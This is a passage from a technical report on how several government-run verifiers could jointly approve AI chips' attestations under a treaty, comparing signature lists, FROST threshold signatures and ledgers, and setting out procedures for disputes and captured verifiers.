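4. Otherwise, check the signature against the hash with that signer's public key. If it is valid, add the ID to the set.
5. Accept the firmware as soon as the set has k members. If the list runs out first, refuse it.

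Say k is 3 and the labels on the list are A, A, X, B, C and D. The first A counts, and the chip skips the second. X doesn't count because it is not authorised, and B doesn't count because its signature is invalid. C and D bring the total to three, so the chip accepts. Because the set holds each ID only once, one government can't reach three by sending its signature three times. Step 3 only saves the chip from checking the repeats.

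An ID enters the set only after its signature proves valid, so an attacker who inserts an invalid signature under B's name ahead of B's real one can't stop the real one from counting.

The algorithm compares IDs, not keys, so if the table lists the same public key under two IDs, whoever holds that key counts twice. The states can prevent this by checking for repeated keys when they approve the table, but no chip can detect that one government controls two different keys.

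Using the algorithm for verdicts would take a few changes. A signature on firmware always means approval, but a verifier can also sign a rejection, so the chip has to check that each signed message is an acceptance. Otherwise three signed rejections would count as approval. Each message also needs an expiry date as well as the hash of the report, or an operator could reuse last month's acceptances.

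Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces*, measured how much extra signatures add to file size and checking time in a system that distributes software packages to robots. Each site keeps a folder of public keys that it trusts, and in strict mode it installs a package only if enough of those keys have signed it. The signature file took 457 bytes with one signature and 1,200 bytes with three. Checking 1,000 packages took 2.46 times as long with three signatures as with one. These figures come from one workstation and might differ on a chip's security processor, but the amounts are tiny. Checking a package with one signature took about 80 microseconds, so checking one with three would take about 200 microseconds.

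Much of the file is formatting. The system uses Ed25519, a common signature scheme, and stores each 64-byte signature as text, which doubles its length. Five signatures would take 320 bytes in raw form.

Qin and colleagues also ran 15,000 simulated attacks and found that requiring two or three signatures caught exactly the same share as requiring one. This is less surprising given that none of the attacks came from a corrupt signer whom the site still trusted, which is the kind of attack a k-of-n rule is meant to stop. Their printed formula for the rule also counts valid signatures, not distinct signers, so taken literally it would let one signer count several times. Petrie and Aarne's algorithm prevents this by keeping a set of IDs.

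A list is easy to check offline, since the chip needs only its table of keys. Changing the membership is more work. A robot operator can add a signer by copying a key file into the folder and remove one by deleting the file, but somebody has to do this at every site. Petrie and Aarne would let an approved update change the table of signers or the number of signatures required. They also point out that licences can reach a chip by any channel, including a data diode, which carries data into an isolated site but not out. Signed verdicts could be delivered the same way.

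### One signature from many key holders

A threshold signature replaces the list with a single signature that looks as if one person made it. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies a well-known method. The Internet Research Task Force published it as RFC 9591, an informational document rather than a standard.

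The group has one private key, s, but each verifier holds only a share of it. For a 2-of-3 rule, the shares are points on a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at s. Suppose s is 7 and the line is f(x) = 7 + 4x. Verifier 1 gets the line's height at x = 1, which is 11. Verifiers 2 and 3 get the heights at x = 2 and x = 3, which are 15 and 19. Any two points determine the line and therefore s, but one point reveals nothing about s, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. If the rule requires k verifiers and k is more than 2, the shares are points on a curve that takes k points to determine. Real keys use this method with remainders after division by a very large prime number instead of ordinary numbers.

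In the version that Connolly and colleagues specify, a trusted dealer chooses the line, hands out the shares and deletes s. A dealer that secretly kept s could sign joint verdicts alone, so rival states are unlikely to agree on a dealer. The alternative is distributed key generation, in which each verifier chooses its own random line and sends every other verifier a point on it. Each verifier then adds up its points to get its share of the group's key. That key is the sum of all the lines' secrets, and nobody knows it. Connolly and colleagues mention this option but don't specify it.

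Signing takes two rounds, usually with a coordinator that holds no secrets:

1. In round one, each participating verifier i draws two secret random numbers, dᵢ and eᵢ, for a single use. It sends the coordinator a public commitment to each, which fixes the number without revealing it.
2. In round two, the coordinator sends every participant the message and all the commitments. Each verifier checks the message, computes its signature share zᵢ, returns the share, and deletes dᵢ and eᵢ.
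3. The coordinator adds the shares to get z and combines the commitments into a value R. The signature is the pair (R, z).

The formula for each share is

zᵢ = dᵢ + ρᵢeᵢ + cλᵢsᵢ

where sᵢ is the verifier's share of the key. The number ρᵢ is a hash that covers the message and everyone's commitments, and it stops an attacker from mixing shares from different sessions. The number c is a hash of R, the group's public key and the message. The weight λᵢ depends only on which verifiers take part. If verifiers 1 and 3 sign in the example, their weights are 3/2 and −1/2, and 3/2 × 11 − 1/2 × 19 = 7. The weighted shares add up to s, although nobody ever computes s, and the result passes the same check as a signature from one signer who held the whole key.

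A verifier must use each pair of random numbers only once. If it signs twice with the same pair, the other verifiers may be able to work out its key share. A government that restores its verifier from a backup would have to make sure that it doesn't also restore old numbers.

With Ed25519, the result is 64 bytes long no matter how many verifiers sign. The chip stores one 32-byte public key and checks one ordinary signature, which it can do offline.

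A single participant can spoil a session by sending a bad share or none at all. The coordinator can find a bad share by checking each one separately, then drop whoever sent it and start again. Under a 5-of-7 rule with two captured verifiers, the coordinator could fail twice before finding five honest signers. Connolly and colleagues refer to ROAST, a protocol built around FROST to deal with this problem.

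When membership changes, the current holders can use a resharing protocol to issue new shares of the same key to a new group, so the chips keep the same public key. But nobody can prove that a former member has deleted its old share, and any group that holds k old shares can still sign. Creating a new key avoids this, but then every chip needs an update, just as with a list.

For a treaty body monitoring a whole fleet, FROST may not save space over a list of separate signatures. With a list, each verifier can sign one file containing its verdicts on all 5,000 chips, and the treaty body counts the acceptances for each chip. Seven signatures, or 448 bytes, cover the fleet. FROST participants must all sign the same message, so verifiers that disagree about a few chips have to agree on a common file first or run a separate session for each chip.

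### What the compact signature hides

Any of the 29 groups that satisfy a 5-of-7 rule can produce the joint signature. Every group's signature passes the same check, so the relying party can't tell a unanimous verdict from one that two governments refused to sign.

A FROST signature doesn't show which verifiers signed, which is a serious drawback for states. If inspectors discover that a bad chip passed last year, a list of the verifiers that accepted it lets the other states investigate them. With a FROST signature, all seven remain under suspicion, and a captured verifier can keep accepting bad chips with little risk of exposure. A government that refused the chip also has reason to object, because the joint verdict is signed under the whole group's key and doesn't show the refusal.

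Lists also allow more complicated rules. Software can easily check a list against the previous section's rule, which requires an acceptance from each of two rival blocs, whereas a standard FROST key can enforce only a minimum number of signers. The relying party can also check one list against different thresholds for a clean record and for permission to run. FROST would need a separate group key for each threshold. In a similar demonstration with robots, Qin and colleagues sent the same five signed packages to three sites that trusted different signers, and each site accepted a different selection.

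A list of acceptances shows dissent only indirectly, because a missing signature may mean that the verifier rejected the chip, lost power, or had its verdict removed from the list. Petrie and Aarne describe the same difficulty with updates: a signature proves approval, but proving that someone did not sign would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the key. The list should therefore include signed rejections as well, and a shared log would reveal a missing one.

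A small neutral state might judge a superpower's chips more honestly if the superpower couldn't see its vote. FROST hides the vote from the public but protects such a state poorly, because the coordinator knows who took part and can check each share against its sender's public key. The governments most likely to punish the state may well be able to see how it voted.

In a multisignature scheme, as Ioffe and Malkhi (2026) describe it in *QUASI*, each party signs with its own key, and the signatures combine into one that certifies a known set of signers. This is a compromise that avoids the trusted dealer and still identifies who signed. With seven verifiers, though, any compact scheme saves only about 250 bytes per verdict, which is little reason to give up a plain list.

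### Voting on a ledger

Oasis, a blockchain network, checks hardware attestations by vote. Oasis' *Attestation Is not Enough* describes how a node submits the attestation of its TEE, or enclave, to computers called validators. Each validator has put down a deposit, its stake, which it can lose for breaking the rules. The validators check details such as the software measurements and the hardware's security version, and reach a consensus on whether the attestation is valid.

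The documentation of Oasis's code on pkg.go.dev lists a function that verifies a node's attestation at a given time and block height, so all the validators can run the same check. The documentation also refers to CometBFT, a widely used consensus program that adds a block of entries to the ledger once validators with more than two thirds of the voting power have signed it. On Oasis, voting power depends on stake. If seven validators had equal voting power, at least five would have to sign, as under a 5-of-7 rule.

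On Targon, a marketplace for rented GPUs, validators independently verify each machine with a combined attestation of processor and GPU, and repeat the check about every 72 minutes, according to TAO Daily's *Intel and Targon (SN4) are Redefining AI Infrastructure on “Untrusted Hardware”*. The network immediately removes machines that fail. On Secret Network, a blockchain, the validators themselves must run on Intel processors with enclaves, and every validator processes every transaction.

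These networks show that many separate operators can routinely appraise attestations together, but rival states would want a different kind of vote. Consensus software is meant to produce one answer, so every validator applies the same policy, and the software treats a validator that gets a different result as faulty. Governments want verifiers with their own policies so that the verifiers can disagree. CometBFT's signatures also apply to a whole block, so they show who approved the block but not who had doubts about one chip in it. And if all the validators trust the same forged evidence, they will unanimously approve a wrong result.

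Stake is also a poor fit because it lets the richest participants buy votes, and a government could easily afford to lose a deposit. A treaty could instead give each state one vote on a ledger with fixed members.

The proof from a large ledger is bulky. A network of 100 equal validators needs at least 67 signatures, about 4,300 bytes, plus data showing that the verdict is in the block. An offline chip also has to know the current validators, who change on an open network as people buy and sell stake, so it must first check a chain of signed changes. It also needs a reliable clock, because former validators no longer have a deposit to lose and could sign a false history.

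The table compares the methods for seven verifiers with equal votes, five of which accept, using Ed25519.

| | Signature list | FROST | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the signatures | 320 bytes | 64 bytes | 320 bytes, plus block data |
| Shows who accepted | Yes | No | Shows who approved the block |
| Change of membership | Chips need a new table of keys | Chips can keep the same key | Chips must follow changes on the ledger |
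| Offline check by a chip | Yes | Yes | Only if someone delivers recent blocks |

States could also use a ledger only as the shared log for their signed verdicts. This amounts to a signature list with an archive, and is probably the best use of a ledger here.

### Signatures that resist quantum computers

A large quantum computer could forge Ed25519 signatures, whether they come from one signer or from a FROST group. Connolly and colleagues say that FROST does not aim for post-quantum security. A forged verdict that expired years ago can't keep a chip running, but it could corrupt a treaty record that must remain convincing for decades. Petrie and Aarne recommend quantum-resistant signatures for updates.

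The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has standardised one such signature, ML-DSA. Its ML-DSA-44 version uses 2,420-byte signatures and 1,312-byte public keys, according to a NIST presentation (Regenscheid, 2026). Five signatures would therefore take 12,100 bytes instead of 320, and a table of seven keys would take 9,184 bytes instead of 224. The increase would hardly matter to a data centre, though a chip's security processor might need more memory. The counting algorithm stays the same, so a list can move to ML-DSA as soon as the verifiers have new keys and the chips can check the new signatures.

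Threshold signatures are at an earlier stage, with NIST still collecting designs through its threshold call. Teams first present a preview and later submit a package with a full specification, working code and test results. NIST's *Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop* (2026) scheduled the packages for October. The third round of previews ended on 13 October, but in late November NIST still had not confirmed the package deadlines.

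The three rounds produced 60 previews, including FROST and three threshold versions of ML-DSA (Mithril, Quorus and TALUS). The Mithril and TALUS teams report patents or pending patents that may apply, which could be awkward in a treaty among rivals. Brandao and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, expect the public analysis to support a report on the designs, possibly with recommendations for future work, so a standard is probably years away. Threshold ML-DSA could shrink the 12,100 bytes of signatures to 2,420, but it would still hide who signed.

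Ioffe and Malkhi's proposal, QUASI, builds on hash-based signatures, whose security depends only on a good hash function. The signer starts with secret values and publishes hashes of them as its public key. To sign a message, it reveals values that depend on the message, and anyone can hash them to check them against the key. Each key can safely sign only one message. A 256-bit message hash splits into 32 symbols of 8 bits. An ordinary hash-based signature covers all 32, but in QUASI each party signs only some of them.

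In the simplest version, 2f + 1 of the 3f + 1 parties sign each symbol, and a valid proof needs contributions from 2f + 1 parties. These two groups always share at least one honest member, so the f captured parties can't change any symbol unnoticed. With seven verifiers, five would sign each symbol, so each verifier would sign about 23 of the 32 symbols. Its contribution would be only about 1.4 times smaller than if it signed all of them.

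A second version uses an error-correcting code to expand the 32 symbols to 96, so that the codes for any two different messages differ in at least 65 places. Each party signs some of the places, chosen at random, and a forger would need at least 65 places that no honest contributor had signed. The saving is greater for larger groups. With 310 parties, each needs to sign only three symbols, which reduces the signing by a factor of more than ten. With 22 parties, each needs to sign 21, a reduction by a factor of about 1.5.

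QUASI needs no dealer and shows who contributed, both of which would suit rival states. But it has no implementation yet, and the verifiers would have to manage a supply of single-use keys. The main obstacle is that it assumes the honest verifiers have already agreed on one statement. Two different statements can have the same symbols in all the places that a particular honest verifier signs. An attacker who finds such a pair can count that verifier's contribution towards both statements if some honest verifiers sign one and others sign the other.

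Because honest verifiers will sometimes disagree, they would have to vote first and use QUASI only to prove the outcome to outsiders. If they voted with ordinary signed verdicts, they would already have a list of them to show outsiders. QUASI makes more sense for a ledger with hundreds of validators, which have to reach agreement anyway and would save much more data.

In December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI reported in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. This is a good reason to make every algorithm in the scheme replaceable. Lists make this fairly easy. During a changeover, each verifier could sign its verdict twice, once with Ed25519 and once with ML-DSA. The chip should require both signatures, because if it accepted either one alone,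 a forger would only need to break the weaker algorithm.

The chip also needs a safe way to receive new checking software. If its firmware updates are signed with the algorithm that has just failed, a forger could install a malicious update before the states install the repair. Hash-based signatures would be a sensible choice for updates, which are rare enough that their larger size hardly matters.

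## What happens when verifiers disagree

A list of separate signatures shows which verifiers accepted a chip and which refused it. A lone rejection may come from one verifier's out-of-date list, but it may also be the first sign of a stolen key, so the states should not decide by counting votes alone.

Disagreements will be common, too. With five verifiers that each wrongly refuse 2% of good chips, the invented rate used earlier, at least one verifier would refuse about 9,600 of every 100,000 good chips in each round. No treaty body could investigate each disagreement separately. But an outdated reference value affects every chip with the same firmware, so the treaty body could open one case for each combination of refusal reason and firmware version.

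### Why verifiers disagree

Even honest verifiers disagree when one has older reference values or a stricter policy than another. One may also have revocation data that is a day old, and so accept a key that NVIDIA has just revoked.

Zhang and colleagues also mention verifiers that malfunction, lose their connection or fall under an attacker's control. That gives six causes of disagreement to tell apart: different reference values, stale revocation data, different policies, software faults, outages and bad faith.

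### Repeating an appraisal

An appraisal is a calculation, so anyone with the same inputs can repeat it. In symbols,

verdict = f(E, C, R, L, P, t)

where f is the verifier's software, E is the chip's signed report, C is the set of certificates, R is the reference values, L is the revocation list, P is the policy and t is the time of the appraisal. The time matters because certificates expire. Somebody who repeats the appraisal a year later has to set the clock back.

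If verifier A accepts a report and verifier D rejects it, a technician can find a cause by starting with D's software and inputs, replacing them with A's one at a time, and rerunning the appraisal after each replacement. The verdict must change at some step, because after the last replacement everything is A's and the report is accepted. The item replaced at that step is a cause of the disagreement. The report is the same for both verifiers, which leaves six items to replace, so this takes at most six runs. If D has two problems at once, the order of replacement may determine which one the technician finds, so the exercise is worth repeating in reverse.

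Sometimes the technician can't reproduce D's rejection even with everything D declared. D's software may have failed once, D may have used inputs it didn't declare, or D may have lied. The replay can't distinguish between these causes, but it does show that the rejection doesn't follow from D's stated reasons.

A replay can't settle a dispute about policy. It can confirm that the chip has firmware version 2.1, that this version has a known flaw, and that D's policy forbids it, but diplomats have to settle whether that policy is reasonable. The states can turn some of these disputes back into factual ones by agreeing on a common list of acceptable firmware, because D would then break the agreement if it refused a listed version. However, a common list gives the verifiers less freedom to disagree, and that freedom is part of the reason for having several.

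Disagreements are even harder to resolve when policies are private, because nobody can replay an appraisal under a secret policy. Deshpande and colleagues expect that some verifiers' owners won't want to reveal theirs. As a compromise, each verifier could post a hash of its policy to the shared log before the round begins. In a dispute, it would show the policy to a small panel, which could check it against the hash. D could then keep its policy from the host, but couldn't invent a new one after seeing the host's report.

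If the host sends zero-knowledge proofs instead of reports, the verifiers can repeat only the proof check. Each proof applies to a particular list of approved firmware, so most factual disputes would probably be about which list was current.

### Verdicts that give reasons

Finding the cause of a disagreement is much quicker if a verdict contains more than a pass or a fail. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) defines a set of codes for this, and *EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) defines a signed message that carries the codes. The codes and fields described below come from the May 2026 versions of these two IETF drafts. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)* page lists newer versions from 30 October and 19 November, so some details may have changed.

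A verifier can report on up to eight aspects of a device, including its identity, configuration, hardware and firmware, and the software it has loaded. It gives each one a whole number from −128 to 127, which falls into one of four tiers. "Affirming" and "warning" mean roughly what they do in ordinary English. "Contraindicated" means the verifier considers the device untrustworthy in that respect, and "none" means the verifier makes no judgment.

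For hardware and firmware, 2 means genuine and supported, and 32 means genuine but with known vulnerabilities. A code of 96 means the verifier recognises the hardware or firmware but considers it untrustworthy, and 97 means the verifier doesn't recognise the hardware or firmware but thinks it should be able to. Some codes have the same meaning for every aspect, including −1 for a malfunction in the verifier and 99 for evidence that fails its cryptographic check.

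| Cause | Typical codes | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Different reference values | Firmware 2 from one verifier, 97 from another | The rejection disappears when both use the same values |
| Stale revocation data | Identity 2 from one verifier, 96 from another | The two revocation lists have different dates |
| Different policies | Firmware 32 from one verifier, 96 from another, for the same flaw | A replay reproduces both verdicts |
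| Software fault | −1, or a 99 from only one verifier | Other software gives a different result from the same inputs |
| Outage | No verdict | The verifier has gone silent on the log as well |
| Bad faith | Any | Nobody can reproduce the verdict, or the verifier keeps refusing one country's chips on weak grounds |

The test for an outage works only if verifiers regularly post something to the log, such as a short signed message every hour. If the hourly messages continue but the verdict is missing, the verifier is online, and either it never received the report or it is withholding its verdict.

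With these codes, a verifier reports only its most serious finding for each aspect, so a second problem may stay hidden until somebody fixes the first. Voit and colleagues also don't require verifiers to show the reasoning behind a code, so a dishonest verifier can choose any code it likes. Still, a false code is easier to check than a refusal given without a reason, because the code makes a specific claim.

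The states would also have to decide how to count a warning. Suppose two verifiers affirm a chip, two give warnings and one rejects it. The chip passes under a 4-of-5 rule if warnings count as acceptances, but fails even under a 3-of-5 rule if they don't. A code in the "none" tier should count as an abstention.

The message format that Fossati and colleagues define can hold much of the information needed for a replay: the policy's identifier, the verifier's software build, the time of issue and, optionally, the full evidence for other verifiers or auditors. It has no dedicated field for the version of the reference values or the date of the revocation list, which are probably the two most common reasons for honest disagreement. States could add both as extensions, since software must ignore any extension it doesn't recognize. They would probably include a hash of the evidence instead of the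 full evidence, which reveals too much about the host.

None of this is mature. In May, the libraries for the format from Project Veraison, an open-source attestation project, were in alpha or pre-alpha. A separate draft from July 2026 adapts the format to servers that combine an Intel processor with a confidential GPU, which is close to the hardware a treaty would cover.

### A procedure for disputes

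Deshpande and colleagues renewed their draft on divided appraisal on 30 October, but it is not meant for rival states, which would have to write their own procedure for disputes. It needs a starting rule about the chip's status. A reasonable one is that a disputed chip gets no new pass, but if it passed the previous round it may keep running until a fixed date. A chip that has never passed has to wait. The steps could then go from cheap to expensive:

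1. Publish reasons. Each verifier posts its codes, the version of its reference values and the date of its revocation list. The chip keeps running, so the host gains from delay. A verifier that gives no reasons by the deadline counts as abstaining.
2. Synchronise reference values and revocation data. The verifiers adopt the newest versions that carry the manufacturer's signature. The chip keeps running and the host still gains from delay, but the manufacturer can also cause it, because only the manufacturer can confirm a disputed value.
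3. Repeat the appraisal of the original report. The chip keeps running unless the updated data reveals something serious, such as a stolen key. A verifier that wants to keep the chip under suspicion gains by stalling, so a missed deadline again counts as an abstention.
4. Request new evidence with a new joint nonce, in case the first report was damaged or incomplete. The chip keeps running only if the host answers on time, so the host no longer gains from delay.
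5. Send the case to a reserve verifier. The chip's status stays the same until the reserve answers. The host gains from delay if it expects a rejection.
6. Inspect the chip. If it keeps running, the host gains by obstructing the inspectors. If it has to stop, a rival gains from a slow inspection.

Standard formats would make step 2 easier. The IETF's working group has one draft on packaging reference values and another on requesting them from their suppliers. The packaging draft was in the working group's final review in November.

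Step 3 can lead D to sign two contradictory verdicts on the same report, if it first rejects the report and then accepts it with newer reference values. The earlier argument that two joint verdicts can't contradict each other relied on honest verifiers never doing this. Each verdict therefore needs a stage number as well as the hash of the report. All the verifiers sign again at the second stage, the relying party counts verdicts together only if they come from the same stage, and a later joint verdict replaces an earlier one.

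Step 4 gives the host a chance to remove forbidden firmware before the chip signs the new report, which will then be clean. New evidence shows what the chip is running now, so it shouldn't erase a rejection of what the chip was running earlier. If the host refuses to provide new evidence, the agreement could treat the refusal as a breach. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state won't cooperate.

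The reserve in step 5 should replace a verifier that abstained, and the relying party should ignore any late verdict from the replaced verifier. Adding the reserve without removing that verifier would turn a 4-of-5 rule into the weaker 4-of-6. Letting the reserve replace a verifier that rejected the chip would be worse, because the host could keep asking for reserves until one accepted it. The states should also fix the order of the reserves in advance, because the joint nonce is not safe for choosing them at random.

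An inspection can settle whether a chip reported truthfully, but not whether verifiers should accept its firmware. Inspectors wouldn't need to open every chip. If 5,000 chips report the same disputed firmware version but 1% of them secretly run something else, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of those.

### Three acceptances, one rejection and one silence

Suppose a host state installs firmware version 2.1 on 2,000 chips, all of which passed the previous round. In the next round, verifiers A, B and C accept the chips. D rejects them with a 97 because it doesn't recognise the firmware, and E sends nothing.

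With three acceptances from five verifiers, the chips pass at once under a 3-of-5 rule. Under a 4-of-5 or unanimity rule, they become disputed but keep running for now.

D posts its reasons, which show that its reference values are a month old. The manufacturer's current signed list includes version 2.1, so D updates its copy and repeats the appraisal, and its result changes from 97 to 2. The chips now have four acceptances, which is enough under 4-of-5 but not under unanimity. If E does not respond by the deadline, the first reserve takes its place, and the chips also pass under unanimity if the reserve accepts them.

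The case goes differently if D recognises version 2.1 and rejects it with a 96 because its engineers have found a serious flaw. Updating the reference values changes nothing. D can try to persuade the others, and if all three change their minds, the chips fail under every rule. If they don't, the outcome depends on the threshold:

| | 3-of-5 | 4-of-5 | 5-of-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First count | Pass | One acceptance short | Two short |
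| D had an old list and now accepts | Pass | Pass | Pass if E or the reserve accepts |
| D objects to version 2.1 itself | Pass | Pass if E or the reserve accepts | Fail |

Under a unanimity rule, the host would have to persuade D or change the firmware. The host may be unable to return to the old version if the chips block downgrades, as many secure devices do, and would then depend on the manufacturer for a repaired one. D gains from delay because the chips' temporary permission to run will expire.

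The 3-of-5 rule has the opposite weakness. The chips pass before anybody has read D's reasons, and D may be right about the flaw. A 96 or 97 should therefore start the first three steps even when the chips already have enough acceptances. The chips would keep their pass in the meantime and lose it if the repeated appraisal left them with fewer than three acceptances.

### Findings that stay ambiguous

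Some disputes will still have no clear answer after all six steps. In an appendix on ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues describe a series of increasingly forceful responses. They write about AI verification generally and don't discuss split votes, but much of their advice applies here too.

Baker and colleagues' dispute procedure begins with requests for clarification. They cite arms control research that recommends a permanent commission of experts to handle these requests. Such a commission could run the first few steps of the procedure. The next step is a focused investigation of the suspicious site or activity, for example with more random checks. The IAEA does something similar when it recounts a nuclear facility's whole inventory, which is slow and expensive. Baker and colleagues see a benefit in the cost, because it gives the inspected state a reason to keep its records in order.

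The next response is to reveal more information. A compliance test that normally returns only yes or no could return more detail, and more people could examine what the host has declared, starting with the host's own employees. In the extreme case, foreign inspectors would read the host's code, which would sacrifice the confidentiality that the rest of the scheme protects.

In an emergency, the investigators could demand that the host switch off some or all of its AI computing during the investigation. This would stop any violation on the declared chips, but at a high economic cost. A false alarm would cost just as much, so a single verifier's rejection shouldn't be enough to trigger a shutdown.

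Finally, the states could apply part of a penalty, or the whole penalty with some probability, to deter a host from splitting one large violation into many small, ambiguous ones. Suppose a host has 20 unresolved cases, and each independently has a 10% chance of being a real violation. No single case would justify a penalty, but there is an 88% chance that at least one is real.

Partial penalties can be abused, because a hostile verifier could produce 20 unresolved cases simply by rejecting chips. A case should count towards a penalty only if other verifiers have replayed the appraisal and confirmed the facts behind the rejection.

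### The Verifier Manager

Zhang and colleagues propose a way to deal with verifiers that often disagree with the rest. A relying party gives a Verifier Manager a short list of verifiers it already trusts, and the manager recommends others that should reach the same results. If a few verifiers then give a minority result, the relying party reports them to the manager, which lowers their reputation and recommends them less often. The draft omits the details of the reputation scheme, and the later draft by Deshpande and colleagues has no section on a Verifier Manager.

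The idea makes sense for one company with hundreds of interchangeable verifiers that have the same reference values. If one disagrees with the others, it is probably broken, and another can easily do its work.

Among verifiers in different states, a reputation system that penalizes disagreement with the majority would punish honest dissenters. Suppose NVIDIA revokes a stolen key and verifier D learns of this before the other four. D correctly rejects the thief's chip while the others accept it, and D loses reputation for being in the minority.

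A lone rejection is probably a mistake, but it may be the only warning of a stolen key. Suppose each of five verifiers independently rejects 2% of good chips by mistake. Among 100,000 chips, exactly one verifier will reject a good chip about 9,200 times. Suppose also that one chip in 10,000 uses a stolen key, and that in a tenth of those cases only one verifier has heard about the theft. The lone dissenter is then right about once and wrong about 9,200 times. A replay could clear up most of the mistaken rejections with little effort.

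A score based on agreement also rewards copying. A verifier that waits for the others' verdicts and repeats them never loses reputation. A captured verifier can also keep its reputation by voting with the majority until a verdict matters to whoever controls it. The states can make copying harder by having each verifier first post a hash of its verdict mixed with a random value, and reveal the verdict only after all the hashes are in. An honest verifier that expects to be the only one to reach its verdict would still lose reputation by reporting it.

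The manager would also influence who judges a chip, which would make it an attractive target for capture. Zhang and colleagues give verifiers run by the same company or alliance as an example of a group that should agree, but rivals want a panel that is not drawn entirely from one alliance.

### Designated chemical laboratories

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the global ban on chemical weapons, judges its laboratories by testing them on samples whose contents it already knows. This is better than judging them by whether they disagree with one another. According to OPCW (2026), a designated laboratory's last three test results must be three A's, or two A's and a B. A laboratory that performs badly can be suspended or lose its designation, and in either case the OPCW stops sending it real samples.

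A treaty body could do the same by buying some chips, installing forbidden firmware on a few of them, and mixing their reports with the host's. Because it would know the right answers, it could lower a verifier's standing for being wrong rather than for disagreeing with the majority. The verifiers mustn't be able to recognise the test chips, so the enrolment list would have to include them without marking them as tests.

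When OPCW inspectors need samples analysed off site, the samples go to at least two independent accredited laboratories. OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis LAB* describes how the inspectors divide a sample into eight portions: one for the inspected state, two for the inspectors to use on site, and five for outside laboratories. OPCW (2003) describes an exercise to rehearse the process, in which a laboratory in Singapore prepared samples for laboratories in South Africa, Britain and the United States to analyse.

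It is unclear what the OPCW does when two laboratories disagree. Two results can't produce a majority, so settling the disagreement would take some further step. If each laboratory uses one of the five portions, the three left would be enough to involve a third laboratory. Signed evidence is easier to recheck because verifiers can copy it perfectly and appraise it any number of times. But they examine only what the chip reported about itself, while a laboratory examines the actual substance.

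The OPCW also doesn't publicly disclose which laboratories work on a particular case, and all the laboratories sign strict confidentiality agreements, according to its *Designated Laboratories*. This secrecy may protect them from pressure, but it makes a disputed result harder for outsiders to check.

In 2018, after somebody poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, two laboratories designated by the OPCW, the chemical weapons treaty body, confirmed the identity of the poison. They also reported a chemical used to make BZ, a different agent, and Russia publicly treated this as evidence against the British account. The Trench's *Novichok between opinion and fact part 2* quotes the OPCW's explanation that it had put the chemical in a control sample to check the laboratories' work. As usual, the OPCW did not give member states the laboratories' full reports. A treaty body that planted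 test chips could face a similar dispute if word leaked that a verifier had rejected one. It could reduce the risk by posting a hash of the list of test chips before each round and publishing the list afterwards.

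## What a single captured verifier can do

The dispute procedure works well for honest mistakes, because a verifier with an outdated list will correct it once somebody points out the error. A captured verifier won't correct itself, and its controller might have it accept bad evidence, reject good evidence, delay its verdicts or leak the information it receives. It can also equivocate, which means giving contradictory signed statements to different parties.

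The table shows what one captured verifier can do when the other four are honest.

| Harm | 1-of-5 | 3-of-5 | 5-of-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a bad chip | Passes it alone | Needs two more acceptances | Needs four more acceptances |
| Rejecting a good chip | No effect if any other verifier accepts | Blocks it only if two others also fail to accept | Blocks it alone |
| Delaying a verdict | No effect if any other verifier accepts on time | No effect if three others accept on time | Holds up every chip |
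| Leaking evidence | Leaks all it sees | Leaks all it sees | Leaks all it sees |
| Equivocating | Creates contradictory joint verdicts alone | Creates them if the others split two against two | Can't create them |

If the threshold is above one, a captured verifier can't pass a bad chip alone, but its vote still counts toward the threshold. At the invented 1% rate of wrong acceptances used earlier, a bad chip's chance of passing under 3-of-5 is about 1 in 100,000 when all five verifiers are honest and about 1 in 1,700 when one is captured. Under 5-of-5 with one captured, the chance is 1 in 100 million, but the captured verifier can block any good chip.

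Delay is harder to punish than refusal because a deliberate delay looks like one caused by a power cut. Under a 5-of-5 rule, which requires all five verifiers to approve a chip, a captured verifier could answer a minute before every deadline. It would never count as abstaining, but every chip would have to wait for it.

No voting rule can stop a captured verifier from leaking evidence, since it receives the evidence before anybody votes. A verifier captured only for spying might vote correctly for years, so its voting record wouldn't reveal the capture. The only real protection is to show verifiers less, for example by using zero-knowledge proofs.

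The last row of the table matters only if the scheme issues joint rejections as well as joint acceptances. Even without joint rejections, a verifier can start a dispute over who lost a vote by telling the host "accepted" and the rival "rejected".

### Seats that vote for their owners

A verifier can be biased without being captured, because its government may openly take sides. The host state's own agency doesn't need a bribe to accept the host's chips, and a rival's agency may refuse the same chips on a minister's orders. Designers have to assume that some verifiers will vote for their governments' interests, and leave enough margin for the scheme to work even if one of the others is captured.

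The earlier example has seven verifiers, with two in bloc A, two in bloc B and three neutral. If somebody captures one of the neutrals, a bad chip in A can collect three acceptances, two from A and one from the captured neutral, so the threshold must be at least four. A good chip in A can lose three acceptances, two from B and one from the captured neutral, which leaves four, so the threshold can't be more than four.

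Only a 4-of-7 rule protects against both. Under 5-of-7, B and one captured neutral could block every chip in A, and under the version that requires an acceptance from each bloc, B could do so alone. But under 4-of-7, a single verifier that signs both ways could complete two contradictory joint verdicts, so the rule suits a scheme in which acceptance is the only joint verdict.

### How an outsider captures a verifier

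*Verifier Governance* (2025), guidance from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, separates three parties that may each be a threat: the organisation that owns the hardware, the one that runs the verification service, and the tenant that writes the policy.

A neutral country's foreign ministry might write its own policy but hire a contractor to run the service on servers the contractor rents from an American cloud company. An outsider could capture the verifier by bribing one of the contractor's administrators or hacking the servers, and the ministry might not notice. A poor country's verifier would be the most tempting target, because the country would probably outsource the most and its vote would count as much as a superpower's.

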